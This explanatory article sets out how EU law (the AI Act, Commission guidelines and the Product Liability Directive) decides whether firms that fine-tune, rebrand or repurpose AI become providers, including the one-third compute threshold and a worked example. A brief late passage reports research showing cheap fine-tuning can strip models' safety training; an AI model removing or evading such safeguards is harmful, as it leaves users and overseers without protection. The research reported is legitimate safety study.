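# How EU law assigns responsibility to those who modify or fine-tune AI models

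## The laws, the roles and the questions a modifier must ask

Many companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products do not train the underlying model. They alter a model that another developer has trained to suit a particular job, and sell the result under their own brand. If the product breaks the rules or hurts somebody, either firm might be responsible, and European Union law has several separate tests for deciding which. Two laws matter most. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024 and regulates how companies build, sell and use AI. The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, dates from October 2024 and replaces a 1985 law on compensation for harm from defective products. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

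### Regulatory duties and civil liability

The AI Act creates regulatory duties, which a company must meet whether or not anyone comes to harm. The heaviest fall on the provider of a *high-risk AI system*, one that the Act regulates strictly because of its use, such as recruitment, or because it is a safety part of a regulated product. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the provider must have risk management, logging, data governance and human oversight in place before the system reaches the market, enter the system in an EU database, and supply instructions for use. The system must also undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it is sold. Afterwards the provider must keep reviewing experience from the system's use, and may have to withdraw or recall the system. Public authorities enforce these duties and can impose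 fines, which do not go to victims. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, fines from the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises AI) go into the EU's general budget.

Article 5 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product a right to compensation. That person, not a regulator, brings the civil claim before a national court. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless, which is why lawyers call this strict rather than fault-based liability. The AI Act, as a regulation, binds companies directly, whereas a directive requires each member state to write its content into national law.

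So a company may owe a fine even if its product has injured nobody, and it may owe compensation even if it has met all its obligations under the AI Act.

### The roles

The AI Act assigns duties by role. Its *Article 3*, as reproduced by the European Commission, defines a *provider* as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. This applies even if the release is free. A *deployer* is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system and runs it on loan applicants is a deployer, and the firm that developed the system and sold it under its own brand is the provider. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that one company can hold several roles at once.

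*Placing on the market* means first supplying a system or model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models counts supplying a model by download, through a cloud service, as part of an application, or through an API (an interface that lets other software send the model requests). A model that a company keeps in-house can also count if the company uses it in a process that is essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. For systems, the Act also covers *putting into service*, which means supplying a system for first use directly to a deployer or for the provider's own use. A company that builds a system purely for itself can therefore be a provider.

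The Product Liability Directive has a different central role, the *manufacturer*, which covers anyone who develops or produces a product, has one designed or made, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their own name on it. Software is a product under the Directive, and a software developer can be a manufacturer. The Directive's definitions distinguish between a product and its components, and do not include "AI model" or "AI system".

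### The line between model and system

Under the AI Act, by contrast, the test a modifier faces depends on the distinction between a model and a system. An *AI model* is the trained component, such as a language model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Under recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become one. An *AI system* is the usable product or service built on one or more models.

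The Act does not define AI models in general. It defines only the *general-purpose AI model*, which displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) exceeds 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows that some models that meet this criterion are not general-purpose, and that some that don't meet it are.

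A modifier first has to know whether it has changed the system, the model or both, because the Act's framework has one test for changes to high-risk systems and another for changes to general-purpose models. A company that rewrites the standing instructions its product gives the model has changed the system but not the model, so the test for models does not apply. A company that retrains the weights has changed the model and also the system, because the model is a component of it, so the company has to consider both tests.

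Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 of models. They traced most of the official wording back to the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definition of an AI system also underlies the one in the AI Act. Between 2019 and 2024, the OECD's notion of a model changed from a representation of the environment around a system to a core component that turns inputs into outputs. The OECD had also stated that its definition of an AI system deliberately leaves liability aside. EU legislators have thus based legal duties on terms that were not designed for that purpose.

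According to Sun and colleagues, anyone who modifies AI in the EU faces uncertainty about what counts as a model or a system, and about how much change is enough to shift responsibility. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, address the amount of change but do not clearly define a model. Sun and colleagues warn that this leaves doubt about whether some modified models are regulated at all.

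For neural networks, they propose defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, which is the exact computational specification the parameters need to produce any output. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects the parts. An element belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters.

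| What the modifier changes | Part of the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Trained parameters |
| LoRA adapter, a small trained add-on to weights that stay frozen | Yes | Trained parameters that do not work alone |
| System prompt, the standing instructions to the model | No | An input |
| Database that the system searches for material to use in answers | No | Data, not parameters |
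| Temperature, which controls how varied the output is | No | A setting |
| Input or output filter | Sometimes | Depends on whether it has trained parameters |

The entry on adapters probably matters most in practice. Without it, a company that fine-tunes with an adapter could argue that it has not changed the model, because every original weight stays the same. The status of filters is less settled, because a trained filter passes both checks, yet elsewhere in the paper Sun and colleagues treat output filters as system components. One could reconcile the two by treating a trained filter that works independently as a second model inside the same system. This would fit their rule that trained parts form a single model when they produce an inference only together. Sun and colleagues also leave open whether the tools available to an AI agent belong to the system, and whether changing a model's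 activation functions (fixed mathematical steps between its layers) but not its weights makes a new model.

Other researchers have started from the size or effect of the change. In 2025, Hacker and Holweg divided modifications into insubstantial and substantial ones, and Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed measuring how far a model's behaviour has shifted. Sun and colleagues object that both approaches assume that we know what the model is. That seems right, but a company may be certain that it has changed the model and still not know whether the change is large enough to count. Sun and colleagues accept that their definitions do not resolve this. They suggest that the Commission adopt the definitions, which have no legal force, through updated guidelines.

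Developers can also face serious consequences for changing only the system around a model. Sun and colleagues describe a September 2025 criminal case in which a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the capacity for explicit text was inherent in the model, but the court focused on the system prompts they had modified and how they had configured the safety constraints.

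### What applies when

The AI Act dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the liability date follows the corrected text of the Directive.

- **2 August 2025:** duties begin for providers of general-purpose AI models. For models already on the market by then, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission can enforce those duties, including through fines.
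- **9 December 2026:** the Product Liability Directive begins to cover products newly placed on the market or put into service.
- **2 December 2027:** high-risk rules begin for systems with a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment.
- **2 August 2028:** high-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as toys and medical devices.

Many sources give a slightly different liability date. The Directive as first published covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026". On 7 May 2026, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December 2026", so the new rules also cover products placed on the market on 9 December.

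The two high-risk dates come from the Digital Omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026. The high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment had been due on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies need to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would carry out assessments. The EU also moved the cut-off for older systems to the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin comes under them only if its design changes significantly from that date on. (The Commission's FAQ still gives the old cut-off of 2 August 2026.) Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Other older systems may first come under the high-risk rules when someone modifies them.

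### One model, two products

Suppose a company downloads a language model whose developer has published the weights for others to use and change. The model has 8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The company fine-tunes the model, training it further on 1 billion tokens of additional data to change what it does. It then builds two products on the fine-tuned model and sells both in the EU. One ranks job applicants for employers, and the other is a home assistant that operates household appliances.

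Both products contain the same fine-tuned model. They differ in the components around it and in their *intended purpose*, the use the provider specifies for a system. The AI Act's risk categories depend heavily on that purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. According to Mayer Brown's summary, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a tool that ranks and filters candidates as high-risk where its scores are the primary input for the decision.

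The home assistant example assumes that the system is not high-risk, which the Digital Omnibus makes plausible. AI inside a regulated product is high-risk only if, among other conditions, it is a safety component. According to the Omnibus, systems intended solely for functions such as user assistance, automation or convenience do not fulfil a safety function. An assistant that starts the washing machine on request fits that description well. One that controls an oven is a harder case, because Mayer Brown reads the narrower definition of a safety component as excluding such functions only where their failure creates no risk to health or safety.

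### The three questions

The company must answer three questions separately. The first two concern what it must do to sell the products lawfully, and the third concerns what it may owe if one of them causes harm. The company cannot reuse its answer to the second question for the third, for example, because the European Commission states that its guidelines on general-purpose models apply only to the AI Act.

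1. Has the company become the provider of a high-risk AI system? Article 25 of the AI Act governs this, partly through a test of "substantial modification".
2. Has it become the provider of a general-purpose AI model? The Commission's guidelines make this depend on whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.
3. Is it the manufacturer of a product that can injure someone? This falls under the Product Liability Directive, which has a separate definition of "substantial modification".

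## When changing an AI system makes someone the provider of a high-risk system

Anyone who builds a high-risk AI system and sells it under their own name is its provider by the ordinary definition. Article 25 of the AI Act applies to people who start from a system that somebody else has already placed on the market or put into service. Under the amended text of *Article 25*, as reproduced by the European Commission, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties by rebranding a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving some other system a purpose that makes it high-risk. *Recital 84*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon, gives legal certainty as the reason for listing these cases. The list provides certainty about rebranding, but much less about modification and changes of purpose.

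### Rebranding, modifying and repurposing

A company that puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes the provider even if it changes nothing else. For example, a staffing agency that licenses a CV-screening system and offers it to clients under its own brand would become the provider. The agency and the developer can divide the obligations differently by contract. Article 25 mentions such contracts only for rebranding, so a company that modifies or repurposes a system probably cannot use its supply contract to leave the provider's duties with the vendor.

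The rule on substantial modification applies to a high-risk system that remains high-risk after the change. The rule also covers deployers, so a firm can become a provider by substantially modifying a system it uses only in-house.

The rule on repurposing applies when someone changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. It expressly covers general-purpose AI systems, such as chat assistants, which are built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. The change need not be technical, and a company that heavily retrains a system does not become a provider under this rule if the system's purpose stays outside the high-risk categories.

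If a high-risk system is a safety component in certain types of regulated product, the product's manufacturer counts as the system's provider when the system reaches the market with the product under the manufacturer's name, or goes into service under that name later.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change to a system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. The definition sets no numerical threshold, for training compute or anything else.

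The condition about foresight makes the original assessment the baseline, so even a big change is not substantial if the provider planned for it, while a modest one that nobody anticipated may be. Schnurr (2026) observes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to draw the first assessment, since a broader one means that fewer later changes will require a new assessment. The Brussels think tank CERRE published the paper in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE states that these companies bear no responsibility for the content, but they have an interest in how freely the law lets firms update their systems.

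The requirements that a change might affect include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. As Article 3(23) is worded, a change can be substantial even if the system still meets all of them, because it is enough that compliance "is affected". *Recital 128*, as reproduced by the European Commission, is broader. It refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a change of operating system as an example. Taken literally, that would make much ordinary maintenance a substantial modification. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them, so the article's narrower wording is the safer guide.

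A system's intended purpose can change without any work on the software. The European Commission's copy of the definitions describes intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A new sales brochure could therefore change a system's intended purpose.

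Schnurr traces the concept of substantial modification to general EU product law and to the Blue Guide, a Commission notice explaining that law. The Blue Guide's rule of thumb is that a modification is substantial if the first risk assessment did not cover it, it makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way, and the product needs further safeguards as a result. This test is more lenient towards modifiers than the AI Act's own definition, which does not mention increased risk. An unplanned change that made a recruitment system more accurate would fairly clearly not be substantial under the Blue Guide, but one could still argue that it "affects" compliance under the Act.

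After a substantial modification, a system legally counts as new and must undergo a new conformity assessment. According to the Blue Guide, however, the company need not repeat tests or produce new documents for aspects that the modification does not affect.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release, for example by adjusting to user feedback. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. In Schnurr's reading, the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, because anything beyond them could create new risks. A system that engineers retrain by hand every year does not learn automatically, but its provider can get much the same result under the definition of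 substantial modification by planning the retraining in the initial conformity assessment.

### What passes to the new provider and what stays behind

The new provider takes on the duties in Article 16, including the risk management, registration and conformity assessment described earlier. It also needs a quality management system, which the European Commission notes should include an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of management and other staff. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Official technical standards would make the work easier, because the law presumes that a system which conforms to them complies. But the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

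The original provider stops being the provider "of that specific AI system". If one customer out of a hundred modifies its copy, the vendor presumably remains responsible for the other ninety-nine. It must also help the newcomer. The 2024 text already required close cooperation, necessary information and reasonably expected technical access, but left the details open. The Digital Omnibus added a list of what this includes where relevant:

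- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16
- information about the system's known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

In a paper finished before the EU adopted the Omnibus, Schnurr complained that the scope of cooperation remained undetermined. The list partly addresses this complaint but leaves open how the original provider should reconcile these duties with its trade secrets, which Article 25 also protects. The Act also does not appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider about its changes. Schnurr points out that a company offering a general-purpose system to many customers through an API may be unable to monitor what they all do with it.

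An original provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This only helps if the system was not already high-risk, so it matters for repurposing but not for rebranding or modification. Read literally, this opt-out disapplies the whole paragraph of the law, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. But the words that follow mention only cooperation and handing over documentation, and it would be strange for a provider to become responsible for high-risk use because it had forbidden such use. Schnurr adds that the law does not settle what form the restriction must take, or whether the provider must back it with technical safeguards.

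A company that repurposes a chat assistant against its vendor's terms takes on all the duties of a high-risk provider, and may have to meet them without the vendor's documentation.

The new provider might still be entitled to help under Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with whoever supplies its parts. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplies covered, which already included AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use. As Schnurr notes, it is therefore unclear whether a vendor that has avoided the duty to cooperate in Article 25(2) has a similar duty under Article 25(4).

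### The applicant-ranking tool and the home assistant

The company in the running example fine-tuned a model, built an applicant-ranking tool on it and sells the tool under its own name. It is a provider under the ordinary definition because it has developed a high-risk system and placed it on the market. This does not depend on Article 25, because the company started from a model and not from someone else's system.

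Article 25 would have led to the same result if the company had started from a finished chat assistant. Schnurr describes a firm that licenses a general-purpose system and sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt. The system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The firm has trained nothing, yet it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the assistant a recruitment purpose. By the same logic, the company in the running example, which fine-tuned its model on a billion tokens, would still be the provider of a high-risk system if it had used far more data or none.

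The starting point does affect whose help the company can demand. The original provider of an AI *system* must cooperate with a new provider, but the developer of the downloaded model supplied only a model. The company therefore has to rely on the written agreement required by Article 25(4). Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt from that requirement, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. If the downloaded model is general-purpose, its developer apparently needs a written agreement with every company that puts the model into a high-risk system, including companies it does not know about. Perhaps a licence with suitable documentation would be enough. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms, which could help, but the provision on those terms lists tools, services, components and processes and does not mention models.

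The home assistant stays outside the high-risk rules as long as its purpose is convenience. If another firm bought it and sold it as a device that shuts off a gas cooker when it detects a leak, the assistant would have a safety function. If the law on gas appliances also required an independent conformity assessment of the product, the firm would have turned the assistant into a high-risk system, even if it had not trained anything.

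### Hard cases

Customers may also change the ranking tool once it is on the market. In one of Schnurr's cases, a retailer buys a system that its vendor had assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate it. The retailer has changed the system's purpose and probably affected its accuracy, so Schnurr's view seems right, and the retailer would become the provider.

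Schnurr also considers less clear cases. In one, the retailer adds no data or functions but uses the system for every job it advertises. Schnurr regards this kind of expansion within a single high-risk use as ambiguous. The system's purpose was already recruitment, which may mean that nothing important has changed. However, the legal definition of intended purpose includes the specific context of use, and an assessment based on shop assistants may reveal little about how the system ranks accountants. Schnurr does regard a move from one listed high-risk use to another as substantial.

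Routine retraining is also difficult to classify, because it can change how the system performs even when the data are of the same kind as before. When the HR department periodically retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, the system may become slightly better for some demographic groups and worse for others. Whether this is a substantial modification probably depends on what the vendor planned for. If the original assessment provided for annual retraining and set limits on how far performance could shift between groups, a system that stays within those limits should not count as substantially modified. Without such a plan, even a small shift might affect compliance.

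The retailer might also use settings that the vendor provides to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This changes who gets interviews without changing the code or training data. The vendor presumably foresaw that customers would use these settings, which is a fair argument that the retailer has not become the provider. The argument is weaker if the vendor tested only the default values.

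In another variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and predictive accuracy changes significantly. The vendor remains the provider but may need a new conformity assessment. The same could happen if the model's developer updated the model behind an API, and the vendor would then have to assess a change it had not chosen.

The definition of substantial modification leaves a gap when one AI system's output feeds into another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and passes the score to others. One of these advises on anaesthetic doses, and another monitors patients for deterioration after surgery, with tighter alert thresholds for those at high risk. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it on newer patient data, under a plan declared in advance, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves.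 This is probably not a substantial modification. But the same score now indicates a different level of risk, and the monitoring system may receive inputs outside the range on which its own vendor validated it, so its alerts may get worse even though nobody has changed that system.

A substantial modification requires a change to an AI system, and the warning system has not changed. Arguably the hospital's combination of systems has changed, but no vendor provided that combination as a single product. Schnurr points to the written agreements with suppliers and to providers' duty to monitor their systems after release. Providers might discover the problem through monitoring, but only after the alerts had begun to deteriorate.

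It can be unclear when employees' use of a general assistant changes its intended purpose. Suppose a company licenses a chat assistant for all its employees, and HR staff use it to summarise CVs. Some also ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills and degrees, but staff still rank the applicants themselves. If this use changes the intended purpose, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, and gives the similar example of university teachers who use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions but grade the answers by hand.

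The definition gives employers some protection because it ties a system's purpose to what the provider intends and documents, and an employee's improvised use doesn't change those documents. An instruction from management to use the assistant to compare all applicants would be harder to dismiss. Article 6(3) may also help, since it allows a provider to classify a system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. Summarising a CV fits that description better than comparing candidates does. Authorities can overrule the classification, so an employer that relied on it would need good records.

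An AI agent may take on a purpose that no person chose. If the provider of an assistant enables it to plan and use external tools, and a customer connects it to company-wide systems, the agent may carry out steps in a recruitment process as part of a broader task. Schnurr concludes that the rule on repurposing is not well suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. The European Commission's preliminary view is that the existing definitions of systems and models are sufficient to cover agents. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification also address interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That helps to decide whether such a system is high-risk, but the vendor and the customer also need to know which of them is the provider.

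### Would companies avoid fine-tuning?

Under Article 25, a company gains little by writing better prompts instead of fine-tuning to avoid new duties. Schnurr's licensee became a provider through a prompt alone. For systems that are already high-risk, Schnurr lists revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that may affect compliance, together with fine-tuning, new tools and altered safety filters. An edited prompt might attract less attention than a training run, but that would not change the legal test. The AI Act's separate test for general-purpose models does give companies some reason to prefer prompts, even where further training would make a better product, because a prompt is not part of the model.

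Schnurr argues that if authorities interpret "substantial modification" too broadly, providers and deployers may put off improving their systems to avoid another round of compliance work. He recommends that the definition generally exclude routine changes, which would suit the companies that supported the series. He also suggests a safeguard that might not suit them. Authorities could require a periodic check on whether many small updates, each harmless alone, together amount to a substantial modification. Some check of this kind seems necessary if routine updates are excluded, since a company could otherwise replace most of a system in small steps. Schnurr acknowledges that it would add to the compliance burden.

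### The missing guidelines

The AI Act's *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, but by early December 2026 it does not appear to have published guidelines on either, even in draft. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues during the year. The draft that followed on 19 May is meant to help companies determine whether a system is high-risk, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. In June, Schnurr still described the guidance on modification and the value chain as forthcoming. A more recent Commission draft on high-risk systems, which Uuk (2026) describes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, is a template for the fundamental rights assessments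 that some deployers must carry out.

Schnurr proposes that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count, similar to the worked examples that already exist for software in medical devices. These lists would help the company with the ranking tool well before any customer modifies it, because by December 2027, when the high-risk rules for recruitment begin, the company must decide which future changes to write into its first conformity assessment.

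## When fine-tuning a general-purpose model makes someone its provider

Under recital 97 of the AI Act, modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose AI model may create a new model. The Act does not specify how large the change must be before the company that made it becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a test based mainly on training compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

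### The one-third threshold

Under the Commission's guidelines, a *downstream modifier* is someone who changes a general-purpose model but is neither its original provider nor acting for that provider. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission cites a similar rule in the Blue Guide, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. *Systemic risk* means large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs to this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models.

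Few small firms could measure these properties, so the Commission gives an indicator. A modifier counts as a provider if the modification used more than one third of the compute that went into training the original model. (The threshold is in paragraph 63 of the July 2025 text, although other paragraphs refer to it as paragraph 60.)

The threshold is relative because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Under a fixed threshold, a company fine-tuning a large model would reach the limit with much less data than a company fine-tuning a small one. In a relative test, the number of parameters cancels out, so a company in effect exceeds the threshold when it trains the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer used.

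This treats large and small models alike, but it allows more fine-tuning of models that were trained on more data. The annex to the guidelines includes one model trained on 36 trillion tokens and another trained on 3.3 trillion. A modifier would need 12 trillion tokens to reach the threshold for the first model, but only 1.1 trillion for the second.

According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the guidelines, the final text makes explicit that the threshold never applies to the original provider. Any further training by that provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle.

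It therefore matters who modified the model, which can be unclear when a company fine-tunes it through an API. The company supplies the data, but the developer typically runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. The European Commission would assess such cases individually, and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, its customer does not become a provider, and the developer must treat the customised version as part of its own model. The company in the running example downloaded the weights and trained them itself, so it is clearly a downstream modifier.

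### The calculation for the example

For large language models that use all their parameters for every token, the Commission accepts the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The table applies this formula to the model in the running example.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
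| One-third threshold | 7.2 × 10^23 ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 1 billion | 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Data needed to reach the threshold | 15 trillion ÷ 3 | 5 trillion tokens |

The fine-tuning took less than 0.01% of the original compute, so the company has not become the provider of a general-purpose model. It would have needed 5,000 times as much data to reach the threshold. The Commission allows a 30% error margin in estimates, which makes no difference here. A company can instead estimate compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, their peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. Either way, the Commission expects the company to document its method and assumptions.

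For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts compute beyond the training itself. If a company trains on synthetic data that is not public, the total includes the compute used to generate it, even for samples the company discarded.

If a modifier does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the relative threshold with a fixed one. The fixed threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk. In the example, the limit would fall from 5 trillion tokens to about 0.7 trillion.

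The test is therefore stricter for almost every model when the original figure is unknown, because general-purpose models normally exceed 10^23 FLOP and those with systemic risk normally exceed 10^25. The fixed threshold also disadvantages larger models, which the Commission wanted to avoid. If the model in the example had 80 billion parameters, the company would reach it with only about 70 billion tokens.

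A modifier may also have no right to the missing compute figure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation that developers must give to companies building on their models covers architecture and parameters. The FAQ mentions computational resources only when describing the documentation for authorities.

### What the new provider must do

A company that crosses the threshold by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model takes on fairly light duties, which under recital 109 cover only the modification. It must document its changes for the authorities and for other companies that build on the model. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, but only for the data it used in the modification. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

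If the company releases the modified model under a free and open-source licence and meets the related conditions, it need not provide the documentation or appoint a representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary. A company that starts from an open model and sells a closed version does not get this exemption. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, the Commission treats crossing the threshold as releasing a new model. The modifier must therefore comply immediately, even if the original developer still has until August 2027.

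The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The European Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, so Article 55 requires the modifier to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training is complete. It can argue that its model presents no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption.

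A company is unlikely to reach this threshold by accident, because a third of 10^25 FLOP is more than four times the compute that the developer in the example used for all of the original training.

### Cases the guidelines leave open

A modifier below the threshold has no duties as a model provider, and it is unclear how far the original provider must deal with the change instead. The Commission justifies the Article 55 duties for large modifications by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such modifications will change systemic risk. This implies that the provider of a model with systemic risk should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and include them in its risk assessment, but the Commission does not say so explicitly. The provider must keep assessing risk throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission defines to include the provider's own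 further development, while leaving modifications by others to separate rules. The provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk has no duty to assess systemic risk.

The guidelines also have no rule for successive modifiers. Suppose one company fine-tunes a model with 20% of its original training compute, and another company then does the same to the result. Together they have used 40%, but neither has exceeded the one-third threshold alone. If the Commission added the two amounts, the later company would become a provider partly because of work it had not done. A single company that fine-tunes a model twice has a weaker case for counting each round separately, since that would let it avoid the threshold by splitting one large training run.

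A modified model can also exceed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP without making the modifier a provider. In a hypothetical example that is not from the guidelines, a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, because the annex to the guidelines counts the compute behind reused weights. The developer would have had to notify the Commission if it had done the extra training itself, but its own model is still below the threshold. The other company does not count as a provider under the indicator, because its modification used only 22% as much compute as the original training.

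If the developer had used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier had added 3 × 10^24, the total would have been the same, but the modification would have been 37.5% of the original compute. The modifier would then apparently have had to meet all the Article 55 duties. The Commission could avoid this odd result by deciding that the first modifier had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, regardless of the indicator.

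A large modification can also make a model less general. The Commission does not regard a model that can only transcribe speech as general-purpose, even if its developer trained it with 10^24 FLOP. A company that retrained a general-purpose model until it could only transcribe speech would presumably have no duties under these rules, however much compute it used.

### Cheap fine-tuning and risk

A company can change a model's risk considerably with far less than a third of the compute originally used to train it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training at fairly low cost while largely preserving its capabilities. Another study found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data could weaken safeguards, so a company might do this without intending to or noticing.

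Cheap changes can also make models more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve models after their initial training. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some techniques, such as better prompting, involve no training and would not count towards the Commission's threshold.

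The experiments on safeguards date from 2023 and 2024, and several used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They show that cheap fine-tuning can remove protections, but not how often this leads to harm. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, report that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the initial training compute. They therefore recommended a threshold of 15%, lower than the Commission's one-third, for a different purpose. The United States would count fine-tuning above that level when deciding whether a model was large enough for the reporting rules in a 2023 executive order,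 which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Their finding is weak evidence against the one-third threshold, because a statistically significant improvement of 2% may not be a significant change in the Commission's sense. They also write that fine-tuning usually adjusts a model's general capabilities without adding much to them, which supports the Commission's view that most fine-tuning does not create a new model.

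CERRE (2025), the think tank that published Schnurr's paper, warned that advances in fine-tuning, small specialised models and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) may quickly make the Act's compute thresholds a poor proxy for risk.

The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities. It chose compute because companies can estimate it fairly easily, and because it wanted to limit the burden on the many firms that have to check whether they are providers. It also accepts that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold. It describes the threshold as primarily forward-looking, since companies may use more compute for modifications in future, and says it may change its approach as technology and the market develop.

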